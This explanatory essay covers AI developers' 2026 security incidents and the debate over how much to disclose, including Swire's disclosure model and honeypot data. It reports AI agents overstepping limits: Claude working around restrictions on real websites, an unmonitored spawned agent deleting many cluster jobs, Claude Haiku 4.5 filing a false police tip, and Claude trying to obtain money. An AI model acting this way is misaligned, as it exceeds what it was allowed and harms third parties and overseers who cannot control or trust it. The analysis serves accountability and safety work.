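Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August disclosed several failures unrelated to hacking tests. In the largest, contractors used its models with the biological-weapons filters off from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reported. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

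Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, people it had asked to attack its safeguards had produced 378, and the other 62 came from neither group. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other undiscovered faults of this kind were now more likely.

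Anthropic's disclosure was detailed but late. Its previous Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off, rated the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic raised that rating to low. It had learned enough to close the gap about four months earlier, and anyone relying on the February rating during those months had no way to know that it was out of date.

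On the same platforms, contractors had also obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. By then the models had been accessible this way for several weeks, and Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks.

The press may have reported this incident first. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group from an online forum had been using Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed that a member of the group had supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, and that Anthropic had confirmed it was investigating. The access began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*.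 Those dates fit the incident in the Risk Report, but the two descriptions of how people got in don't quite match, so they may be of separate events.

Anthropic noticed another failure only because it caused damage. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

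Anthropic redacted one incident in full from the public report. Readers know a little about it because the company had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents, and then published the review. Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as Anthropic's own model. It judged the missing incident to be among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

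The report also discloses that Anthropic had again trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude, because the filters for removing them had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic found this after the reporting period ended on 15 July and could have withheld it for months but, as thezvi notes, included it anyway.

### Real websites and a false police tip

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

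In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to press reports, the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's large search had found no other incident as serious as the first four, but less serious ones could still have occurred. A false tip does little harm to a computer system, but detectives might have spent time on it. The police had no practical way of knowing that it came from an AI model until Anthropic told them. When the people affected cannot recognise an incident themselves, whether they hear of it depends on the developer's threshold for reporting.

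### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August asking about the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said Anthropic had neither released the logs nor fully answered most of the questions.

He gave most weight to his question about how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its permitted environment, whether Anthropic had told anyone, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. This is arguably the most useful question in either letter, because Anthropic had chosen which incidents to describe, and a total would show how many it had left out.

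Casar also listed these as not fully answered:

- which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones
- whether anyone had warned Anthropic of the danger beforehand
- what instructions the models had received, and what their written reasoning showed
- how Claude had tried to obtain money during one of the incidents, and how close it came
- when staff must report an incident to company leaders, the people affected and the government
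- whether Anthropic would guarantee that nothing similar could happen again

By September he had OpenAI's technical report for comparison. Since OpenAI staff had seen signs in May, he asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anything odd before 23 July, and who was responsible for checking the network logs. He also asked Anthropic to commit to a similarly detailed report, and set a deadline of 15 September. Individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer without a subpoena.

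Anthropic's later assessment publicly addressed some of this. There had been other incidents besides the three. Anthropic published the results of its follow-up experiments and the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, including the failed attempts to find money. It also tested the assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents, which Casar had said no outsider could evaluate. Anthropic found that the filters on one model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents and that the safeguards in another product would have blocked two.

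Casar's sharpest criticism was that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company would have caught the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's account of what its monitoring missed largely supports this criticism.

### Incidents that outsiders exposed

Some developers have known about an incident without making it public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, said the executives chose not to disclose it because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Under that reasoning, a company would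 not have to disclose the theft of even its most valuable research ideas.

Anthropic accidentally leaked internal material twice in spring 2026. Fortune reported in late March that the company had left unpublished material, including a draft about Claude Mythos, where anyone on the internet could read it. Days later, outsiders found that Anthropic had included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public release. Anthropic blamed human error both times.

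Outsiders have exposed similar mistakes at other developers. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet that contained users' chat histories and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek and published its findings after the company closed the database. In May 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had posted a key online that gave access to private models. GitGuardian, a firm that searches for exposed keys, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum within days.

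One case at Google became public through the courts. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems, starting in 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Outsiders can find an open database or a working key without the developer's help. They are much less likely to find a fault in a private test environment or a filter that has stopped working, so the public depends mostly on the developer to disclose those problems.

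### How long the public waited

The delay in each case is the time the developer or tester took to notice the incident, plus the time it then took for the public to hear about it.

| Incident | Began | Until the developer or tester noticed | From then until publication | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems | 11 July 2026 | 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
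| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 (earliest) | About 3 months | 1 week | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | At least 6 months | Unclear | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | 25 July 2026 | Up to 3 days | 1 week | The institute |
| Biological-weapons filters off | May 2025 | About 11 months | About 4 months | Anthropic |
| Vendor key | Spring 2026 | Several weeks | About 4 months | Anthropic, or possibly Bloomberg in April |
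| False police tip | July 2026 | About 2 months, including time to report it | Unclear | Anthropic |
| xAI key | By March 2025 | About 2 months for the security team | Days | Krebs |
| Intrusion at OpenAI | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | At least 15 months | The New York Times |

In the OpenAI row, the time to disclosure depends heavily on what counts as noticing. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after it connected its models to Hugging Face and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the agents' behaviour in late May.

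Anthropic disclosed the July incidents within a week of finding them, but it did not disclose the two failures it dealt with in April until its next scheduled Risk Report, about four months later. A fixed schedule gives a company a regular occasion to disclose, but it also lets the company hold bad news until the next report.

The table cannot show how common such incidents are or which developer has the most. Anthropic fills more rows than any other developer, but it also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer with the same faults would not appear if it never looked for them, or if it found them and said nothing. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

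The delays are also biased downwards, especially for recent incidents. If two filters failed in July 2026, and one developer noticed after a week and the other after eleven months, a table drawn up in December 2026 could include only the first failure.

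## Four views on how much to disclose, and to whom

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls on its model weights and redacted caveats on six of them. People who think about AI security would have handled those caveats in at least four ways. Some would publish them, perhaps after a short delay if Anthropic could close the gaps quickly. Others would publish the list and redact the caveats, roughly as Anthropic did, as long as vetted outsiders could read the full text. Some would rather brief the government and the cloud companies that host the models, and tell the public much less. Others would have little confidence in the list, with or without its caveats, until an independent auditor had tested the controls.

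Few people hold any of these views without exceptions. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have between them argued for versions of three.

### Publish by default

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key overnight, much faster than it can replace a cipher machine that every unit uses. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Security engineers now apply it to far more than ciphers, because one disgruntled employee can defeat any defence that depends on a secret design by revealing how it works.

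AI developers are badly placed to keep this kind of secret. At least 200 Anthropic employees read the full Risk Report, presumably including the six caveats. If each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of leaking the text, losing it to a hacker or secretly working for someone else, the chance that none of this happens in a year is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, but the attackers most able to recruit an employee are the ones Anthropic says it cannot stop. A supporter of publication would say that the redactions mainly keep the caveats from customers, journalists and legislators.

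Secrecy also makes neglect easier. A manager who knows of a gap that outsiders don't know about can keep putting off fixing it. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument, and publishes its roadmap partly because security work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. The blogger thezvi, praising Anthropic for describing its failures in August, wrote that they "don't go away when you fail to talk about them".

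The most detailed argument for openness is about outsiders who find flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their own systems, especially when people use those systems in ways the developers did not plan for. Outside researchers bring different methods and knowledge of other subjects, and they do not answer to the company. The paper builds on a 2025 argument by Longpre and others for letting third parties report AI flaws, and it documents how awkward reporting still is. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

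They found that many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or which one to use. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Organisations do not normally pass on the reports they receive, so someone who finds a flaw that affects many companies' models has to report it to each company separately. FLARE-AI, the team's attempted remedy, is a single form that can send the same report to several developers and coordinating bodies.

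None of this calls for instant publication. Longpre and colleagues complain that people post many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, because the proper channels are hard to find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise recommends coordinated disclosure, through centres that would use tags to route reports to subscribers. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The paper also recommends a safe harbour, which would protect researchers from legal action if they follow agreed rules in good faith.

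Fear of legal action may already be keeping some researchers quiet. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies and gave half of them no marks for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The paper links the low scores to earlier evidence that unclear company policies discourage outside research.

The evidence that outsiders find what staff miss is decent but mixed. After reading the August Risk Report, thezvi concluded that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. But Anthropic's automated attacker beat the best entries from paid outside hackers in almost every comparison the company published. The institute is also a government body with special access, so its success is stronger evidence for disclosing to vetted testers than for publishing.

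Outside scrutiny also works much better for products than for the protection of weights. Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, but testing the limits on data leaving Anthropic's servers requires the company's permission, and trying without it would probably be a crime. Readers of a published caveat might still spot a design mistake, but few could do more.

Publication is hardest to defend when the developer cannot fix the weakness. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows how their system works, but that assumption doesn't require them to publish its flaws. A company can design its defences as though foreign spies know about a weakness and still keep it from everyone else, because secrecy may at least delay an attack.

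Their best reply is that other people most need the information in the years before a fix, when customers have to decide what to entrust to the company and legislators have to decide whether it should be training stronger models. The reply depends on the claim that most attackers skilled enough to exploit the gap already know of it.

### Publish the limits and withhold the details

Anthropic's practice is based on the idea that someone judging a risk and someone planning a break-in need different information. Its policy page still includes an October 2024 description of the security it was then planning. Anthropic (2026) explains there that it had balanced transparency against the need to protect "sensitive security details". Among other things, it disclosed a plan to install fake model weights as bait to detect intruders. An attacker who reads this learns to distrust every copy of the weights,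 which probably helps Anthropic. Revealing where the fakes were would help attackers avoid them and add almost nothing to a customer's understanding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report, and describes the list as incomplete:

- **Law:** export controls, national security restrictions or contracts may forbid publication.
- **Intellectual property:** the text may reveal trade secrets or training methods.
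- **Public safety:** someone could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy:** the text may concern identifiable people.

Public safety is the only reason on the list that directly concerns attackers. Redacting intellectual property protects Anthropic from competitors, which is an ordinary business aim, but does not by itself make the public safer from hackers. The two reasons can overlap, since a stolen training method is also useful to a foreign state. It therefore helps to check which reason Anthropic gives for a redaction before accepting that secrecy was necessary.

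AI developers also have a reason for secrecy that older industries did not. According to the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company left out certain weaknesses in how it monitors its own AI agents to keep the information out of search indexes and future models' training data. The blogger thought this reasonable but still counted it as a further loss of transparency.

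Wang and colleagues, independent researchers who marked companies down for saying so little about the security of their model weights, also concede that "maximal transparency" could undermine that security. But they deny that this justifies how little the companies had published. They divided the commitment on weights into three parts: security practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who has access. At least one company had published something on each part, while 11 of the 16 scored zero on all three. The researchers conclude that "Pareto improvements" are possible, meaning that some companies could tell the public more without giving anything up. For example, only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat programme, and disclosing this seems unlikely to have helped a spy.

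This view defends redaction on the promise that someone outside the company will read the redacted text. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot risk report, giving all the redacted text to METR and to an internal team assigned to challenge the report, and asking both whether the redactions were appropriate. Under the current policy, a full outside review would have to assess whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the redactions fairly balance Anthropic's interests against the public's. The reviewers would also say whether any redacted passage is relevant to their disagreements with the company. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

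Anthropic decides what to redact from its own reports, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or protects the company from embarrassment. The most troubling example is the incident that Anthropic removed entirely from its August report, because the company could have said more, even according to its own model.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic has published plenty of embarrassing things, including its eleven-month filter failure. They can also point to the staff who read the unredacted report. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Staff scrutiny is a useful check, but many employees presumably own Anthropic shares, so a passage that would embarrass the company could cost them money.

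Outside review would be a better answer, but Anthropic does not yet have to complete one. Its policy requires a full review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model capable enough to automate AI research or double the pace of progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that standard, and in August it said none did. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, can ask for a review anyway, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so.

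Even a perfect rule about redactions would not cover evidence that a developer never puts in the document. METR reviewed one section of the February Risk Report, on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. The section nonetheless relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as the results of internal tests. Omitted evidence leaves no black bar, so the public cannot judge how much is missing by counting redactions.

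### Tell governments and affected parties in confidence

Coordinated disclosure offers little guidance for weaknesses that may take years to fix, such as the lack of isolated networks. People who favour confidential channels conclude that a developer should tell whoever can do something about the weakness. An intelligence agency might warn the company that a particular foreign service is interested in it. A cloud provider can change how it runs its machines. Most members of the public can't do anything to help, and a published list of weaknesses would show attackers where they are most likely to succeed.

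This view has fewer prominent defenders than the others, perhaps because people who prefer private channels tend to make their case privately. But it influenced the commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The companies promised to protect their unreleased weights and to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and it covered models' capabilities and safety. A company could therefore keep its promise to protect its weights without telling the public anything.

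In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed, among other rules, that developers "work with the government to defend against major threat actors". He also wanted companies to report serious safety incidents promptly, but didn't specify whether the public should see those reports. Anthropic already plans to disclose one kind of danger privately. If its models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it says it will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, which few people would want published, and share them with policymakers.

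The claim that publication helps the best-resourced attackers most is plausible, but it needs an assumption. Let *k* be the chance that an attacker already knows of a weakness, and *u* the chance that the attacker could exploit it if told. Before publication, the chance that the attacker can exploit it is *k* × *u*. Afterwards it is simply *u*. Publication therefore adds

(1 − *k*) × *u*.

For an amateur, *u* is close to zero, so publication makes little difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state intelligence service could exploit half of the weaknesses it learned about, and a criminal syndicate a fifth. If the state already knows of one weakness in five, publication raises its chance of exploiting any given weakness by 40 percentage points. If it already knows of four in five, publication adds only 10 points, less than the 14 points that a syndicate would gain if it already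 knew of three in ten. In general, states benefit most from publication when their spying has been fairly unsuccessful, and people who favour secrecy because states are so capable seldom mention this.

The argument for telling the people affected by an incident is simpler. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July could change their passwords and check their records whether or not anyone else heard about the break-ins. Even people who favour confidentiality would struggle to defend OpenAI's failure to tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion.

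Outsiders cannot tell confidential reporting from silence. In September, Rep. Casar's office was still asking Anthropic whether it had told any government body about certain events, so apparently even a member of Congress did not know. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies shared non-public information with the government and found it for only two of the 16, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing, but such agreements do not require a company to provide a list of its security gaps.

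Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI, and Anthropic, for example, supplies a version of Claude to American users with security clearances. An official whose agency depends on a model may not want its weaknesses to become a scandal. Intelligence agencies also sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them. A developer with customers all over the world has to choose which governments to tell. If it tells only the US government, a hospital in France that relies on the same model won't find out about the weakness.

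Supporters of this view could address some of these worries by having each developer publish how many weaknesses it reported in the past year, to which agencies and on what dates, without describing them. The agencies could confirm the figures. This would show that the developer was using the channel, though not that it had reported everything, and would be a considerable improvement on the present arrangement.

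### Wait for independent confirmation

Even an unredacted version of Anthropic's list would leave most readers unable to tell whether the ten controls work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust. Many of the important details are properly confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. Readers also cannot tell whether a company has softened or omitted bad results. The researchers think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries.

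Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with deep access to non-public information should check developers' claims and judge their practices against set standards. The auditors would publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Investors already rely on auditors in a similar way when they trust a company's accounts without seeing its invoices. Brundage and colleagues also note that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains do.

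The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its information security and the models it uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which an audit of products on sale would miss.

Brundage and colleagues hope to get companies to accept audits partly through insurance and government purchasing rules. They also want a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Amodei goes further and wants the law to require outside testing. He says Anthropic supported transparency laws earlier because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce evidence for better rules later. He thinks that evidence has now arrived, above all in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and that it is "time to go beyond transparency".

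Amodei wants AI to be regulated much as aircraft are. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block the release of one that posed unacceptable risks. Critics may suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need, and he wants safeguards against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

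However, a developer could perhaps pass every test that Amodei would require while its description of its own security remained unchecked. Those tests cover the risks a model poses in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also asks for strong standards for protecting weights and regular attacks by testers, but he does not say that an outsider must confirm that the company meets those standards. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover the developer's description directly.

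The hardest problem for supporters of audits is that the audits they most want are not yet possible. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit provides. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the researchers say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. In the meantime, an audit might make a false claim more believable, because the company often pays its auditor and its systems change so fast that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Every audit also means more people know about the company's security weaknesses, which will worry anyone who favours confidential channels.

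The researchers answer each of these. They would start with the lower levels and state clearly how much confidence each audit gives. Findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. These proposals are sensible, but most have not yet been put into practice. Several of the researchers work at organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably benefit from demand for audits.

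Readers can also take this view too far. A company that claims its security will stop any criminal has an obvious motive to exaggerate, so readers should want confirmation. But a company that admits it can't stop a foreign state gains little by inventing the weakness, so readers can reasonably believe the admission without waiting for an audit. They still need an auditor to find out whether the company has admitted everything. If developers thought nobody would believe an unaudited admission, they'd have one less reason to make any.

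### Three questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a company owes people who bear risks they never agreed to. But much of it depends on three questions that evidence could help answer.

If capable attackers usually know about a developer's weaknesses already, Anthropic gains little by hiding its six caveats. If they usually don't, the risk of publishing depends on how much the details help them. Anthropic's practice rests on the assumption that an attacker learns little from the statement "we cannot stop state hackers" and much more from an account of how a particular control fails. Someone who thinks that even the general statement attracts attackers has a reason to prefer disclosing weaknesses confidentially.

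**Does candour earn trust and help developers coordinate?** OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find incidents of its own. If this happens often, publishing protects far more people than the publisher's own customers. But if frank developers mostly attract lawsuits and hostile headlines while quiet ones keep their customers, companies will say less, and perhaps search less hard for their own faults. Confidential sharing might then spread the same lessons with less harm to the company.

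**Can outsiders check whether the company's statements are true?** The case for withholding details depends on reviewers who can judge what the public doesn't see, and confidential reporting depends on officials who can tell when a developer has left something out. If auditors can do this well, a developer can keep its most dangerous details secret and still give the public good reason to trust it. Otherwise, an audited claim may be little more trustworthy than the company's own word.

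## Whether publishing a weakness invites attack

Publishing a weakness helps attackers who did not already know about it, and helps defenders who can now fix it or work around it. Researchers have measured both effects for flaws in ordinary software, and some have studied what follows when companies admit to losing personal data. There is much less evidence about model weights, so whether publishing invites attacks on them depends on how far the older findings apply.

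### Swire's model

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, tried to work out when disclosure helps security and when it does harm. He thought the programmers' saying that there is "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" were each right in some conditions. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The examples in this table illustrate his four cases.

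| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map that anyone can already buy | Open source: program code that outside experts check for mistakes |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the positions of booby traps around a base | Information sharing: details of a live attack, sent to other likely victims |

How much publication helps attackers depends largely on how often they can try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire imagined a leaf-covered pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but if that person survives or has friends watching, later trespassers will walk around it. A secret defence therefore loses its value faster when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

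Computers make repeated attacks easy. Swire describes a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. A burglar facing those odds in a building would probably not try, but a hacker can copy the program and try each way in on a new copy until one works. Defenders can respond by moving barriers between attacks, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned earlier. They can also use hidden surveillance, which stays secret longer than barriers do because an attacker who hits a barrier learns where it is, while one who passes a hidden camera usually learns nothing.

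Whether a defender needs to disclose a weakness publicly depends partly on who has to act to fix it. An army knows its own soldiers and can order them to repair a wall, so it does not need to tell the public that the wall is weak. The maker of a popular program may have to reach millions of users whom it does not know and cannot command, and any message that reaches them will also reach attackers.

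Swire's model ranks each factor only as high or low, so the blog Shostack + Friends called it "semi-mathematical" in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, objected on a mailing list that attackers can run any program as often as they like, so a real attack is never their first encounter with a trap inside it. Swire replied, in the exchange preserved in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), that they can't do this when the program runs on someone else's computer. Both points apply to AI, because attackers can experiment privately without limit on an AI model that anyone can download, but not on one that runs on its developer's servers.

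### What the model implies for AI developers

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that several AI companies use to run their models. Attackers can install the same software on their own computers, experiment unnoticed and share whatever works. Every company that uses the software has to install the repair. Swire's conditions favour publishing the flaw, preferably once a repair exists.

A missing control around model weights, by contrast, is close to Swire's military case, because publishing the details would help attackers much more than anyone else. A developer might, for example, require two people to approve access to weights, but the rule might not cover one old server. Outsiders cannot test this without breaking in, and a clumsy attempt might alert the security team. Only people at the developer or at a cloud company that hosts the server can close the gap, and the developer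 can tell them privately.

But secrecy protects less against an intruder who is already inside. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions last for years, so state hackers may have plenty of time to map a company's controls without triggering an alarm, and an employee can simply look at them. Hiding this kind of gap therefore probably works best against competent criminals, and worst against the states and insiders that Anthropic says it cannot stop. If a developer can keep only a few secrets from those attackers, it should probably choose the ones about how it detects intruders, as with Swire's hidden camera.

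The case for secrecy is weaker for an unreliable safeguard, such as a filter that sometimes lets through questions about biological weapons. Anyone with an account can try different wordings, see at once which ones work and post them online. Secrecy therefore hides the filter's unreliability mainly from people who haven't tried. But the developer can watch the attempts, close accounts and change the filter overnight, and users don't have to install the repair. A developer that has released its model's weights has none of these advantages, because it cannot repair copies already downloaded.

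Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure had features of both. A contractor could have discovered it by asking one forbidden question, but other people had no easy way to find out. If Anthropic had announced it before switching the filters back on, attackers would have learned that they could avoid the filters by getting work as contractors. That risk justifies waiting until the company had closed the gap in April 2026, but not waiting about four months more, unless other gaps of the same kind remained.

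Companies also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to attackers. Swire argued in his 2001 draft that firms with monopoly power and government agencies will tend to hide more than is good for society. His later *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats competition and security as separate motives for secrecy. His model gives outsiders a rough way to tell the two apart. If attackers can test something themselves with little effort, a company has a weak argument that it must hide that thing for security.

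### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Let *m* be the chance of a successful attack in any month and *t* the number of months until the developer fixes the gap. The chance of at least one successful attack before the fix is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*t*.

All the figures below are invented for illustration.

| What the developer does | Monthly chance of a successful attack | Months until fixed | Total risk |
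|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the gap secret | 2% | 12 | 21.5% |
| Publishes the details, and fixes it quickly | 6% | 3 | 16.9% |
| Publishes the details, but fixes it no faster | 6% | 12 | 52.4% |
| Publishes only that the gap exists | 2.5% | 6 | 14.1% |

In this example, publishing the details triples the chance of an attack each month, but it can be better or much worse than secrecy, depending on how quickly the gap is fixed. It is better only if it gets the gap fixed within just under four months. Publishing only the gap's existence is better than secrecy only if it gets the gap fixed within about nine and a half months. As a rule of thumb, if publication makes attacks three times as likely each month, it has to cut the time to fix by more than two thirds.

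Some gaps take just as long to fix whatever the developer says about them. Suppose a developer has no isolated network and needs three years to build one. The total risk is then about 52 per cent if it keeps quiet, 60 per cent if it publishes only that the gap exists, and 89 per cent if it publishes the details. The case for admitting such a weakness therefore rests on the customers and legislators who have to make decisions before it is fixed. Their decisions reduce the harm a successful attack would do, which the calculation leaves out.

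The table also omits the best option, which is to fix the gap in three months without telling anyone. A developer that did this would face a total risk of only 5.9 per cent, and could publish afterwards with little added risk. Secrecy is dangerous in the example because the company takes a year to fix the gap instead of three months. But getting a company to hurry is difficult when nobody outside knows there is anything to fix.

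### Setting a deadline

The software industry addresses this risk through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a flaw is reported privately and then published after a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) is released or a deadline passes. The report often goes through a coordinating body such as CERT, a centre in the United States that collects such reports. Attackers get no help from the report while it is private, and the deadline discourages the maker from delaying the patch.

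This only works if the prospect of publication makes companies hurry. The best evidence that publication speeds up repairs is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records of flaws from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a public database. It found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

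A faster fix may still not make publishing the details safer than secrecy. If a fix that would have taken 12 months is finished two and a half times as fast, it takes just under five months. In the worked example, the total risk from publishing the details would then be about 26 per cent, slightly higher than under secrecy. The risk from publishing only the gap's existence would be about 11 per cent, if that alone put the company under the same pressure, which it might not.

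The pressure to fix a weakness may also be weaker when the developer publishes it voluntarily. In the software cases, an outsider often forced a company to act when it would have preferred to wait. A developer that volunteers a weakness has usually already decided to deal with it, and it sets its own deadline. Anthropic is trying to put this pressure on itself with its roadmap, but it has postponed a security goal, which shows how easily a company can move its own deadline.

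### What attackers do after publication

The most direct evidence on attackers comes from decoy computers called honeypots. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost anything that tries to connect to it is suspicious. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one. They also noted whether the flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched at the time.

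One study compared flaws that became public with flaws that stayed secret over the same period. Publication added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A regression that controlled for fixed differences between flaws put the increase at only about 0.11. Both estimates suggest that publication attracts attacks, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

Patches also helped attackers. A patch shows what its maker changed, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from that. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch, and 16 days after for flaws with one. In the simpler comparison, patching a flaw that was already public cut attacks by about 0.48 a day, while patching one that had been secret raised them by about 0.25, though the increase could easily be due to chance. A developer that waits for a fix before publishing therefore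 still risks attacks on anyone who has to install the fix and hasn't yet done so.

Only 44 of the study's 328 flaws attracted any attacks in the periods studied, so attackers ignored most of the flaws they could have read about. There were 153 cases in which a flaw attracted attacks during one of the nine periods. Of these, 37 involved flaws that nobody had yet published, so some attackers knew about weaknesses that the public did not.

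Arora and colleagues warn that honeypots provide no evidence about attacks aimed at a particular organisation or attacks by its own employees, which are the ones a developer guarding valuable weights most fears. Although their results are good evidence about attackers who probe systems across the internet indiscriminately, they are weak evidence about a spy agency that has already chosen its target.

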